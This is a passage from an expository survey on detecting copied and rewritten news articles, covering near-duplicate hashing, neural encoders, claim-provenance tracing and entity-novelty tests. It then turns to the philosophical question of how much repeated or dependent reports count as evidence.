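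Changing a few words shifts the totals only slightly, so similar pages get fingerprints that differ in few positions. Manku and colleagues found that a limit of three differing positions worked reasonably well. Each fingerprint takes 8 bytes, compared with 24 for the shingle-based fingerprints of Broder's group, a difference that matters for billions of pages. But Manku's group was looking for pages that differed only in small details such as advertisements, counters or time stamps, so its limit may be too strict for agency stories that editors have cut.

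### How accurate the CC-News program is

A detector's precision is the share of the copies it flags that are real, and its recall is the share of all real copies that it flags. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* reports both for its program, which compares five-word shingles from the first 2,000 characters of each article and looks for pairs with an estimated similarity of at least 0.6.

The program had wrongly linked 27 of the 150 labelled pairs, so its precision was 82%. All 27 errors came from shared boilerplate such as login pages, paywall notices and report templates. When the researchers deleted every line that appeared in at least 20 articles, the program still linked 119 of the pairs, of which 116 were real, so precision rose to 97%. The deletion also lost seven real links, about 6% of those in the sample.

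Text repeated across many pages can make unrelated pages look like duplicates. Broder and colleagues found that nearly all the shingles shared by more than 1,000 pages were machine-generated text, and ignored them. In *Duplicate News Story Detection Revisited*, Alonso, Fetterly and Manasse studied 5.5 million pages from news sites. An earlier method, SpotSigs, looked only at phrases that followed common words such as "the" and "is", on the theory that menus seldom contain such words. On these pages, it still matched many unrelated stories because they shared boilerplate. When Alonso and colleagues ignored phrases that appeared on many pages, their best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88, compared with 0.84 for SpotSigs.

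This remedy may be harder for an auditor to apply. A baseline might include only three pages from a local newspaper, so the newspaper's paywall notice would appear three times, too few for a rule that requires 20 appearances. The auditor could collect more pages from each site to learn which lines repeat. Pages that consist almost entirely of a paywall notice need particular care, because any two from the same site will look like copies even if the articles behind them differ.

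To measure recall, the CC-News researchers edited copies of 200 articles as a newspaper might, removing the agency credit, the dateline and the first line, then cutting the last 30%. The program linked 92% of these copies to their originals, with a median similarity of 0.81. That is higher than the 0.70 in the earlier example, probably because the program compares only the first 2,000 characters. In an article of more than about 2,900 characters, the cut at the end falls outside that range.

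The 92% applies to one pattern of editing. The program's recall on all the real copies in CC-News is unknown, because nobody has a complete list of them. A copy that begins with several new paragraphs would be harder to catch, because most of the agency text might lie beyond the first 2,000 characters. When the researchers compared the last 2,000 characters as well as the first, the share of linked articles rose from 18.9% to 20.0%. Some of the additional links were real copies, and others came from standard closing text, such as rating agencies' disclaimers.

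The program missed all 200 rewrites by the language model phi4, and every rewrite of the same articles by Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The median similarity to the originals was between 0.04 and 0.06.

### Neural encoders

In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) built NEWS-COPY, a collection with a near-complete list of copies, which the CC-News researchers could not do. It contains 27,210 front-page articles that American newspapers published between 1920 and 1977, with 122,876 pairs of duplicates. News dates quickly, so most reprints of a story appear within a few days. To create the test data, trained students went through every front-page article in the collection from four days and grouped the copies.

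The copies are difficult to match because editors had shortened many of them and the software that turned the scanned pages into text made frequent errors. With five-word shingles, the average pair of duplicates has a Jaccard similarity of 0.23, and 19% of pairs have no ten-word sequence in common. A similarity threshold of 0.6 would miss most duplicate pairs.

Silcock and colleagues compared shingle methods with neural encoders. An encoder is a neural network that turns an article into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that a program can measure how close two articles are. The researchers trained theirs on labelled pairs of articles so that the embeddings of copies were close together and those of other articles were far apart. They also tested a variant in which a second network examined the closest articles two at a time.

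The scores below use the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well a program's clusters match the correct ones. A perfect match scores 100 and a random grouping scores about 0.

| Method | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing | 73.7 |
| Full comparison of shingles | 75.0 |
| Neural encoder | 91.5 |
| Neural encoder with a check of each close pair | 93.7 |

The training mattered more than using a neural network. An off-the-shelf encoder, built to compare meaning, scored 70, below both shingle methods. The trained encoder's false matches were typically updated versions of a story or different articles with the same quotation. It was most likely to miss copies when editors had cut the text heavily or the scanned text was full of errors.

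The researchers also ran their encoder, without retraining it, on RealNews, a collection of about 13 million online news articles. It placed 902,019 articles in clusters, while hashing placed 81,994. In a sample of the clusters that only the encoder found, 20% were wrong. Part of the gap comes from the hashing settings. Those used for the old newspapers had produced 40 times as many pairs as the encoder, many of them false, so the researchers switched to ten-word shingles and a threshold of 0.8. These settings miss copies that have been even moderately edited. For example, cutting the last 30% of the ferry story would hide the copy.

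*Newswire* (Silcock, 2024) used an encoder of this kind to find reprints among about 138 million article texts from a century of American newspapers. *RETSim* (Zhang, Vallis and colleagues, 2023), by Google researchers, used a much smaller network, trained on web text with deliberate typing errors so that small changes in spelling would not hide a copy. On NEWS-COPY it scored 83.1, compared with 78.3 for MinHash and 69.5 for SimHash.

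The RETSim comparison leaves out the 2022 encoder, which had scored 91.5 but had the advantage of training on old newspaper articles like those in the test. Zhang, Vallis and colleagues scored 4.6 points higher with MinHash than Silcock's team had, because they chose different settings. RETSim reached 83.1 only when it compared articles in chunks of 512 characters. When it compared whole articles, it scored 70.4, because many duplicates in NEWS-COPY differ greatly in length. Encoders thus have the same difficulty with shortened copies as Jaccard similarity does.

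An encoder's training pairs strongly affect what it matches. *News Deja Vu* (2024) trained the NEWS-COPY encoder further on pairs of modern articles about the same news story, and the resulting encoder matches similar stories instead of copies. An auditor who used such an encoder to collapse a baseline would put all eight independent reports of the ferry sinking in one cluster. General-purpose embeddings carry a similar risk. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* compared articles with rewrites of them and with independent reports of the same events. Depending on the embedding model, the median similarity was 0.89 to 0.98 for the rewrites and 0.84 to 0.94 for the independent reports, which leaves little room for a threshold between them.

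### From pairs to clusters

Once a program has a list of matching pairs, it has to group the pages into clusters. The simplest rule puts two pages in the same cluster if a chain of matches connects them. If page A matches page B and page B matches page C, all three go in the same cluster, even if A and C don't match. Because similarity isn't transitive, this rule can group pages that are very different. Broder's example is a paper that goes through many versions, each roughly the same as the one before, although version 100 is probably very different from version 1.

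Rolling news can produce the same effect. Suppose an agency updates its eight-paragraph ferry story through the day, each time adding two paragraphs at the top and dropping two from the end. If all the paragraphs are the same length, successive versions share six of their ten distinct paragraphs, a similarity of about 0.6, so the program links them. The first and third versions share four of twelve (0.33), and the first and fifth share no text, but all five end up in one cluster.

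There is a limit to how quickly similarity can fall along a chain of linked texts. One minus the Jaccard similarity behaves like a distance, so the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If each link has a similarity of 0.6, and so a distance of 0.4, then A and C are at most 0.8 apart and their similarity is at least 0.2. After three such links, no similarity is guaranteed.

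Chaining was rare in CC-News. Of the 4,974 clusters examined with three or more articles, only 5% included a pair with a similarity below 0.6, and none had a pair below 0.3. 98% of the articles were direct near-copies of the earliest article in their cluster. However, the check used a sample of about 28% of the archive, which may have lacked some of the pages that connect dissimilar articles, so a fuller collection could contain more chains.

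An auditor can guard against chaining by requiring every page to match the earliest page in its cluster. In the rolling story, the third version would then start a new cluster. Silcock and colleagues used Louvain community detection, which finds groups of densely linked pages and separates groups joined by only a few links. Both remedies can put real copies in different clusters. All five ferry versions originate with the agency, so chaining correctly groups them by origin here, even though the first and last pages share no text.

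### Choosing a threshold

A threshold of 0.6 means little without the other settings. The two ferry sentences have a similarity of 0.54 with three-word shingles and 0.23 with five-word shingles, and comparing only the opening of each article changes the score again. An audit that reports its threshold should also report the shingle length, the extractor and how much of each page it compared.

Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. Rodier and Carter measured this on 2,167 web news articles in 68 groups of near-duplicates. When they required half of the shingles to overlap and compared the first 80% of each article, precision was 0.991 and recall was 0.803. When they required only a fifth to overlap and compared the full text, precision fell to 0.971 and recall rose to 0.940.

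The second setting had the better F1 score, but Rodier and Carter preferred high precision for their application, a system that monitors the news for disease outbreaks. If the system wrongly hides an article as a copy, analysts may miss an early warning, while an undetected copy only gives them some extra reading. An auditor has to weigh different consequences, because a missed copy gives one origin extra weight in the baseline and a false match takes credit from an outlet that did its own reporting.

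The outbreak system also treats an article as new if it is nearly identical to an earlier one but gives different numbers of infections or deaths, because analysts need the latest figure. The NEWS-COPY annotators likewise labelled updated stories as different articles. An auditor who counts origins would probably want to merge an update with the earlier version, since the same agency gathered both figures. Precision and recall scores from these studies therefore don't transfer directly to an audit, which may define a match differently.

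Precision also depends on how rare copies are. In the NEWS-COPY test data, 54,996 pairs are duplicates and about 101 million are not. A program that wrongly linked one in a thousand of the non-matching pairs would create about 101,000 false links, nearly two for every real duplicate pair. Two search results for the same question are much more likely to be copies than two random articles are, so the same program could have higher precision on search results.

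For these reasons, an auditor should test the threshold on pages from the baseline itself. Alonso and colleagues, for example, selected 456 pairs spread evenly across the range of similarity, labelled them by hand and chose the threshold with the highest F1 score on a sample of pairs. They also checked neighbouring values, and with one of their methods the score stayed fairly flat from 0.25 to 0.75. An auditor should fix the threshold before calculating any skew, because anyone who has seen the results could choose the value that gives the verdict they prefer.

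For some collections, the exact threshold makes little difference. In CC-News, the share of articles with a near-copy was 19.9% at a threshold of 0.5, 18.6% at 0.6 and 17.4% at 0.7, because most of the copies detected were almost identical and passed all three. Lowering the threshold further would do little to catch model-written rewrites. At a threshold low enough to wrongly flag 5% of a comparison set of articles on similar subjects, *Copies Are Not Confirmations* caught only 6% of the rewrites by phi4.

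## Shared origin without shared wording

Programs that compare wording usually miss rewritten copies. An auditor may still be able to connect a rewritten copy to its source by asking where its information came from. Claim-provenance clustering groups claims, which are single statements that are either true or false, by the origin of their information. It works on claims instead of whole pages because one page can combine claims from several origins.

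The method is easy to confuse with event clustering, which groups articles about the same event. In *Real-time News Story Identification*, Škvorc, Ivačič and colleagues (2025) built an event-clustering system for a media-monitoring archive. It looks for particular events, places and people, so it should separate reports of two football matches even if the texts are much alike. In their labelled data, 6,400 Slovene articles covered 4,028 stories, the largest with 134 articles. The grouping doesn't show whether those 134 articles rest on one press release or on dozens of reporters' work. In the ferry example, all twenty pages would form one cluster.

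Figures from event clustering can therefore be mistaken for copying rates. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026), a study of financial news, grouped articles about a company when their titles and summaries were similar enough. It found that 55% of articles were follow-up coverage of a story already running. Some of these may have repeated the first report and others may have contained an exclusive interview, but the grouping did not test for origin.

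### Tracing claims to their roots

In *Who said it, and Why?*, Zhang, Ives and Roth (2020) introduced the claim provenance graph, which shows how a statement reached its present form. Each point is a source paired with its statement, and each link connects a statement to an earlier one that influenced it. A source with no earlier influence is a root. To build such a graph for a baseline, an auditor splits the pages into claims, matches claims with the same meaning, looks for clues to their origin, and links later pages to earlier ones until each chain reaches a root.

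A language model can split a page into claims. In *Attributable by Construction* (2026), the model returns each claim with a word-for-word quotation from the page, and software drops the claim if it can't find the quotation there. The quotation may still not support the claim, so the system scores support separately. Each claim also has to make sense on its own, so the model rewrites "She said it was leaking" as "Commander Ruiz said the bow door was leaking". It can make mistakes when it replaces the pronouns.

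A shared number is not enough to show that two claims have the same origin, even though numbers usually survive rewording. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) checked whether the figures in papers written by AI research agents could be traced to a source. A checker that looked only for the same number accepted 87% to 95% of the claims that had the wrong source or none. Comparing each number's context as well raised precision from 0.77 to 0.92, but the checker then accepted only 60% of the traceable claims.

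The clues to origin vary in strength, and each can mislead.

| Clue | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agency credit or dateline | The agency did the reporting | Editors often remove it |
| "According to" phrase | The person or body named made the statement | The outlet may have taken the statement from another report |
| Link | The outlet used the linked page | The link may only give background |
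| Timestamp | The earlier page can't have copied the later one | Some sites change the time when they update a page |
| Shared quotation | Both pages rest on one speaker | The speaker may have talked to each reporter separately |
| Shared names and figures | Both pages rest on one account | Accurate reports of one event share many of them |
| Registry number | Both pages describe one study | Many pages leave it out |

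Software can detect some of these clues. Zhang, Ives and Roth trained a model to identify which of the people and organisations mentioned in a passage had made a given claim. Its precision was 0.72 and its recall 0.81, so more than a quarter of the sources it picked were wrong. Their system then merges different names for one source, such as "NY Post" and nypost.com.

Timestamps can rule out many false links. *Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) compared English-language articles from the Slovenian Press Agency with reports it had received from 15 foreign agencies, in seven languages. The study found 8,432 pairs of sentences with similar meanings. In more than half of the pairs, the Slovenian article already existed when the foreign report arrived, so it couldn't have used that report. From the remaining 4,004 pairs, the researchers kept only the earliest match for each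 sentence in the Slovenian agency's articles, which left 1,087. They assumed that the earliest match was the most likely source, but the real source could have been an agency outside the 15 or a reporter's own phone call.

Links can also record how one statement derives from another. The provenance graph distinguishes identical statements, paraphrases and statements that follow from an earlier one. *TROVE* (2025) uses finer labels, including summary, expansion and fusion.

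The final step is to group claims by root. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal rule for this. A report inherits the roots of the reports it draws on and can add its own, and each root counts once however many reports inherit it. A page that mixes agency copy with an interview can therefore appear in two clusters. Huang's group supplied the links between reports and treated finding them as a separate problem, but finding them is most of an auditor's work.

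Zhang, Ives and Roth used 495 questions from a fact-checking site to test whether tracing articles to their root sources helps in judging claims. They counted each source as a vote on whether a claim was true. Counting only the root sources gave more accurate verdicts than counting every article in the search results.

### Three reports of one sinking

Three invented reports show how the steps fit together.

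| Outlet and time | Report |
|---|---|
| Harbour Gazette, 10:40 | Coastguard commander Ana Ruiz told reporters on Monday that crews had pulled 43 people from the water after the ferry Calder sank off Port Ellis. She said the sea had entered through the bow door. |
| Island Radio, 11:30 | Fisherman Tom Hale was hauling in nets when the Calder went down. "The bow door was open and the sea poured in," he told Island Radio. He took six people aboard. |
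| Northern Post, 12:15 | An unsecured bow door let in the water that sank the Calder, the coastguard believes. Rescuers saved 43 people, Commander Ruiz said at a briefing in Port Ellis. |

The reports contain three main claims. The Gazette and the Post both say that rescuers saved 43 people. All three outlets say that water came in through the bow door. Only Island Radio says that Hale took six people aboard.

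Both newspapers name Ruiz, and the phrases "told reporters" and "at a briefing" suggest a single press conference. An auditor who confirms this can link both pages to it. According to the radio report, Hale spoke to the station, so he is that report's origin. The rescue figure then appears on two pages but has one origin, while the bow door claim appears on three pages and has two.

The Post published after the Gazette, so it could have rewritten the Gazette's report instead of sending someone to the briefing. The mention of Port Ellis as its location hints that a reporter attended, but doesn't prove it. This doesn't affect the count of origins, because the claims lead back to Ruiz either way.

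Near-duplicate detection would treat these three reports as separate, because no two of them share a sequence of five words. Event clustering would group all three as one story. Only provenance clustering would group the two newspaper reports together and keep the fisherman's report separate.

### The entity-novelty test

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* proposes a simpler test, which compares two reports without looking for their origin. A rewrite changes the words but keeps most of the names, dates and numbers. A reporter who gathers information separately usually comes back with new ones, such as another witness. The test measures the share of items in a later report *r* that are absent from an earlier report *o*:

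*N*(*r* | *o*) = |*E*(*r*) \ *E*(*o*)| / |*E*(*r*)|.

*E*(*r*) is the set of distinct items in the first 2,500 characters of report *r*. It includes quoted passages and the entities that the language-processing program spaCy recognises, such as people, places, dates and amounts. The test flags the later report as a copy if the novelty score *N* is below 0.4.

Suppose the program finds four items in the Post's report: Calder, 43, Ruiz and Port Ellis. The Gazette has three of them, but it has "Ana Ruiz" instead of "Ruiz". The test requires an exact match, so "Ruiz" counts as new. The novelty is 1/4, or 0.25, and the test links the two newspapers. Island Radio's report has five items, and only Calder appears in the Gazette, so its novelty is 0.8.

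To test the method on real news, two of the researchers labelled 250 pairs of differently worded articles without seeing the scores. They agreed on 225 pairs, including 100 that were independent reports of the same event and 63 that shared a source. The table compares these with rewrites by phi4.

| Later report | Pairs | Median novelty | Flagged as copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 200 | 0.21 | 91% |
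| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details | 200 | 0.31 | 74% |
| Independent report of the same event | 100 | 0.68 | 1% |
| Journalist's report from the same source | 63 | 0.57 | 17% |

The researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen rewrite has a lower novelty score than a randomly chosen independent report. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against the 100 independent reports, the AUC was 0.98 for rewrites by phi4 and Llama 3.2 and 0.99 for those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. For phi4, it fell to 0.95 when the researchers told the model to add three or four plausible details, such as names and quotations, so that the rewrite would look like original reporting.

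Other measures did about as well on this comparison. TF-IDF, an old technique that compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight, also reached 0.98 on the phi4 rewrites, and the best embedding model reached 0.97. Neither difference from the entity-novelty test was statistically significant. Entity overlap alone scored 0.99 and quotations alone 0.58, so the quotations contributed almost nothing.

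The gap was wider at a fixed threshold. When the researchers set each measure to flag 5% of an automatically selected comparison set, entity novelty detected 91% of the rewrites, TF-IDF 64% and the embedding models between 46% and 75%. But that comparison set included many articles about different events, so these figures are less reliable than the AUCs for the 100 labelled pairs.

A baseline may contain many rewrites of one story, and a single missed copy adds a false origin. The researchers generated ten phi4 rewrites of each of 20 articles and linked a rewrite if it matched the original or any copy already linked. The test caught all ten rewrites for 17 of the 20 articles and missed 6% of rewrites overall. When the rewrites contained invented details, it caught all ten for only half of the articles and missed 20% overall.

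### Why journalists' rewrites escape

The test caught only 11 of the 63 pairs in which journalists had worked from a shared source. The language models had instructions to keep every name and number, and in the plain rewrites they had nothing to add. But journalists who rewrite an agency story or a press release usually add names and figures. If the Post had also named a passenger, the ferry's owner and the year of its last inspection, its report would have seven items, four of them new. Its novelty would be 0.57, the median for the 63 pairs, and the test would treat the report as independent.

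Journalists also leave out shared items, which raises the score further because new items then make up a larger fraction of what remains. Shortened names and differently cut quotations have a similar effect. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would catch 30% of the same-source pairs but would also flag five of the 100 independent reports.

Writers also often combine several sources. In the Slovenian data, Kuntur and colleagues found that only 4.4% of the matched pairs linked one sentence to exactly one other. In the rest, at least one of the two sentences also matched others, which suggests writers had merged, split or summarised the originals. The openings of the Slovenian articles were more often original than the middles and ends, so comparing only first paragraphs would miss much of the reuse.

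On the 63 same-source pairs, ordinary shingle comparison beat the entity test, with an AUC of 0.90 against at most 0.63, because some journalists had kept long passages. An auditor should therefore run both tests. Even then, heavily rewritten agency stories will often pass as independent reports unless someone checks them for credits and "according to" phrases.

### Copying inferred from shared mistakes

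Researchers who combine databases face a similar problem, since websites often take data from each other without credit. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, infer copying from shared mistakes. Two sources that give the same correct answer may have reached it independently, but if they make the same rare mistake, they probably share an origin. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, compare this to how teachers detect copying in a multiple-choice quiz.

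The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence. Dong's group start with a 20% chance that one of two sources depends on the other. They assume that a source is wrong about 20% of facts, that each fact has 100 equally likely wrong values, and that a copier takes 80% of its values from the other source. Two independent sources then give the same true value with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If one copies from the other, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768, because 80% of the values are copied and the other 20% agree as often as independent ones. The other rows are calculated the same way.

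| Observation for one fact | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | × 1.2 |
| Same false value | 0.0004 | 0.160 | × 400 |
| Different values | 0.360 | 0.072 | × 0.2 |

Suppose two newspapers each give ten details about the ferry. They agree on eight, all correct, and differ on two. The starting odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so the new odds are 0.25 × 1.2⁸ × 0.2² = 0.043, a probability of about 4%. Now suppose one of the eight shared details is wrong because both newspapers misspell the captain's name in the same unusual way. The odds rise to 0.25 × 1.2⁷ × 400 × 0.2² = 14.3, and the probability to 93%.

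A shared mistake is strong evidence of a shared origin only if the mistake is rare. If a detail had only two plausible wrong values, a shared mistake would multiply the odds by about 8 instead of 400, and the probability in the second case would be only 23%. An old casualty figure that many outlets failed to update would be weak evidence for the same reason.

The method also requires knowing which values are true, and copying can hide that. If three databases share a false value because two of them copied it, a simple vote would accept it. Dong's group therefore alternates between estimating the true values and estimating who copies whom. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources share three values. The first round put the chance of dependence between those two at 87%. After the algorithm identified all three shared values as true, the chance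 fell to 18%.

They also tested the approach on lists of authors for 1,263 computer-science books from 877 online bookstores. For 100 books, they compared the results with the names on the covers. Simple voting was right for 71% of the books, and voting that discounted likely copies was right for 83%. The improvement supports the method indirectly, since it doesn't confirm which bookstores copied.

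None of this shows who copied from whom. A later paper, *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015), uses accuracy as a clue to the direction of copying. If the data two sources share are much less accurate than one source's data overall, that source is probably the copier. For news, timestamps can help too, although Berti-Equille and colleagues warn that a slow independent source can look like a copier.

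The method is hard to apply to single articles because two news pages may share only a few details and no mistakes. An auditor could pool details from many stories to judge whether one outlet tends to copy another. But a local newspaper might copy its national politics coverage and do its own reporting on its town, so a general tendency wouldn't show where any one page came from. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) reviews later methods that also track how sources update their values over time. In news, an error that remains on a page after the agency has corrected it could indicate that the page came from the agency.

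### Registry numbers in medicine

One clinical trial can produce several papers, such as a main report followed by analyses of safety or of particular groups of patients. These papers may have different authors, titles and results, and share little wording. Medical researchers often don't have to infer that the papers share an origin, because public registries give trials identifying numbers.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving erenumab, a drug that prevents migraines. The main report of the STRIVE trial and a later analysis of its data both trace to registry number NCT02456740. The report of another erenumab trial, ARISE, traces to NCT02483585. A reader can tell from these numbers, without comparing the text, that the three papers provide evidence from two trials.

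Krishna's group cite the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, which tells reviewers to link multiple reports of one study while keeping the useful information from each. They also describe Aggregator, a tool that uses records in PubMed, a database of medical papers, to group articles that probably report the same registered trial. Such tools help because articles don't always give a trial number. Krishna's group checked publication records and study descriptions as well as trial numbers. Language models can still give too much credit to a second report of one trial, even when they identify the two reports as connected.

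A trial's registry number makes a good provenance key because it identifies the study and stays the same however authors describe the results. News has no widely used equivalent. The closest is probably the tag that some syndicated pages use to point to the original article, but it identifies only that article, so it can't be used to link separate stories by two reporters who attended the same press conference. Registry numbers have a similar limit, since they can't be used to tell whether different trials share a sponsor or investigators.

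### Origins that no method recovers

All these methods depend on some trace of the origin, and sometimes no trace exists. In the invented ferry reports, Commander Ruiz may have learned about the bow door from Hale, who had six survivors on his boat. If so, the claim has one origin instead of two, but an auditor couldn't tell that from the three reports.

Anonymous sources cause the same difficulty. Two newspapers that each quote "a person close to the inquiry" may have spoken to the same person or to different people. Zhang, Ives and Roth assume that a claim comes either from the writer or from someone the article mentions, and leave uncited influences to future work. When a page gives no usable clue to its origin, an auditor should record the origin as unknown, because counting the page as independent would assume separate reporting without evidence.

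Shared mistakes can sometimes reveal a hidden source. In one simulation, Dong and colleagues deleted the most accurate independent sources but kept their copiers. With at least 50 sources in the data, the algorithm identified true values as accurately as before. But those copiers had taken most of their 100 values from the deleted sources. When an official leaks one true fact to two newspapers, there is no shared mistake to reveal the common source.

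Collusion is even harder to detect, because separate outlets can agree to publish the same falsehood and each write its own story with its own details. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* simulated this by inserting one false claim into both articles of an independently reported pair. Its text and entity tests linked 5 of 513 of these pairs (1.0%), about the same as the 1.2% of honest independent reports that they linked by mistake. Dong's group found a similar weakness in their simulations. Their algorithm accepted no false values even when 1,000 sources copied everything from one dishonest source, but six falsifiers were enough to make it accept one when the copiers took only half of their other values from that source and filled in the rest at random.

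Evidence from outside the articles may help. VIGINUM found shared servers and page code that would have connected the Pravda sites even if every article had been worded differently. But such evidence shows who runs the sites, and an auditor would still have to find out where each claim began.

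## What a repeated report is worth as evidence

After grouping the pages of a baseline by origin, an auditor must decide how much the repeats are worth as evidence. In the ferry example, twelve printings of the agency story support its claims no better than one does if the copying was mechanical. If a page's editor checked the story, or its reporter repeated part of the work, the page adds some evidence, but usually much less than an independent report would.

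### The argument for counting an origin once

In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its contents are true. The extra copies can't help him, because the press would have printed the same story in every copy even if it was wrong.

The argument behind this example has two premises. The first is that a report supports a claim only to the extent that the report would be less likely if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the report if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the agency had a 90% chance of reporting that the ferry's bow door was open if it was open, and a 10% chance if it was shut. The ratio is 9, so a reader who started with even odds should put the probability of an open door at 90%.

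The other premise is that, once the agency has published, a mechanical copy is equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false. Each copy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying 9 by 1 any number of times still gives 9.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, put the argument in this form when asking whether a layperson should side with the larger of two groups of experts. One example is a guru whose followers adopt every opinion the guru holds. Another is a rumour, which becomes no more credible when a third and a fourth person repeat it uncritically. If H is the claim, X is the first person's statement of it and Y is the second person's, then

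P(X, Y | H) / P(X, Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

The last bracket is what the second person contributes. For a blind follower, both probabilities in it are 1, so it equals 1. It also equals 1 if the follower agrees only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A newspaper that prints 40% of the agency's stories, choosing them by how much space it has, is an example.

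The value of a copy also depends on what the reader has already seen. The first of the twelve newspapers a person reads provides the full ratio of 9, and a second adds nothing.

### Objections

The first premise concerns how reports relate to the truth, which is easy to confuse with how they relate to each other. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) examines the philosopher Finnur Dellsén's supposed proof that, other things being equal, experts' agreement is more reliable when they are more independent. Dependent experts agree more often, but the proof assumes that they agree no more often than independent experts when a hypothesis is true, so all their extra agreement must occur when it is false. The opposite assumption would reverse the result. Two reporters who pool their notes on the ferry depend on each other, but each may catch a mistake that the other would have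 made alone.

The second premise has a minor exception. If one newspaper misprints the agency's figure of 43 survivors as 48, a reader can spot the discrepancy by checking another copy. Extra copies therefore help a reader catch copying errors, but not errors in the agency's own reporting.

A more serious exception arises when the person repeating a claim could have rejected it. Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle is true in general and argues that its proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Coady offers a qualified defence of going by the numbers, but accepts that Goldman identified something real, which economists study as information cascades. In a cascade, people follow earlier choices and stop using their own information.

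Jennifer Lackey developed a related objection in 2013. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains it with a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three classmates' papers. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have the other, which Chad copied from Beth. On Lackey's view, the value of Chad's answer as evidence depends on how he copied it. If he checked Beth's working, her answer has passed a test that Anna's hasn't. If he checked only that Beth was good at logic, his copying is still some evidence of her reliability. His answer adds nothing only if he would have copied whatever she wrote.

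Lackey also distinguishes complete dependence on a source from partial dependence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate the partial kind with two experts who accept a claim after reading the same new book. Each brings separate expertise to the book, so a novice who hears from both has more reason to believe the claim than a novice who hears from one.

Goldman had already allowed for such cases. In his account, the second person adds support if they are more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Someone who listens to the first person's reasons, looks for objections and finds none that holds up meets this condition. Goldman and Lackey agree that someone who merely repeats a claim adds no support, while someone who checks it adds some. They differ mainly over whether to call the person who checks it dependent.

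Barnett counts two opinions as one if someone who knows the first can predict the second with certainty. In Barnett's example, Dawn judges the sex of a chicken by its head movements, and millions of other people judge it by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says the bird is female and everyone else says it is male. Everyone looked at the bird for themselves, but the millions were bound to agree with each other, so the two answers are equally likely to be right.

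For the same reason, two newspapers that separately interview the ferry company's spokesman add up to one report of his claim.

### An editor who checks an agency story

Goldman's formula gives the evidential value of an editor's check. In the table, the agency story has already appeared and has a likelihood ratio of 9. Each row shows what a different second page would add. The percentages are invented.

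| Second page | Chance it appears if the claim is true | Chance it appears if the claim is false | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical copy | 40% | 40% | 9 | 90% |
| Copy, editor stops 1 in 10 false stories | 40% | 36% | 10 | 91% |
| Copy, editor stops half of false stories | 40% | 20% | 18 | 95% |
| Independent report | 90% | 10% | 81 | 99% |

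Even the editor who stops half of false stories adds much less evidence than an independent reporter. Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, which makes logarithms convenient for comparing the two. This editor's ratio of 2 is worth log 2 / log 9, or about 0.32 of an independent report. The less careful editor's check is worth about 0.05.

Several editors may also check a report with the same source. If all twelve newspapers phone the same coastguard officer and the officer is misinformed, all twelve checks fail. The eleven later calls add no evidence by Barnett's test, because anyone who heard the officer's first answer could have predicted the rest.

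A newspaper's choice of a trustworthy agency, which corresponds to Chad's checking that Beth is good at logic, adds even less. The choice is some evidence that the agency is reliable, but a reader who already knows the agency's record learns little from it.

Auditors rarely see these checks. The Cardiff researchers found visible attempts at verification or context in only half of the stories that relied on a single primary source. A reprint adds evidence only if the outlet checked the story, so an auditor can reasonably treat it as a mechanical copy unless the page mentions a check.

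John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a layperson may assume that two experts who share an opinion formed it independently of each other. Goldman replied that two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if neither influenced the other. News outlets likewise share agencies and press releases, which is another reason to record a report's origin as unknown if it has not been traced.

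### The value of partly dependent reports

Suppose twelve reporters each use a ferry company's passenger list to count the people on board. If the list omits a school party, all twelve totals will be too low. Each reporter may also miscount. Averaging the totals would cancel out much of the miscounting but would not correct the omission.

Let every report have an error variance of *v*, and let the errors of any two reports have a correlation of *r*. The average of *k* reports then has a variance of *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, while the average of *n* independent reports has a variance of *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

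*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This is the independent equivalent, the number of independent reports that carry as much information as the *k* dependent ones. For twelve reports, it falls quickly as the correlation rises.

| Correlation between errors | Independent equivalent of twelve reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 |

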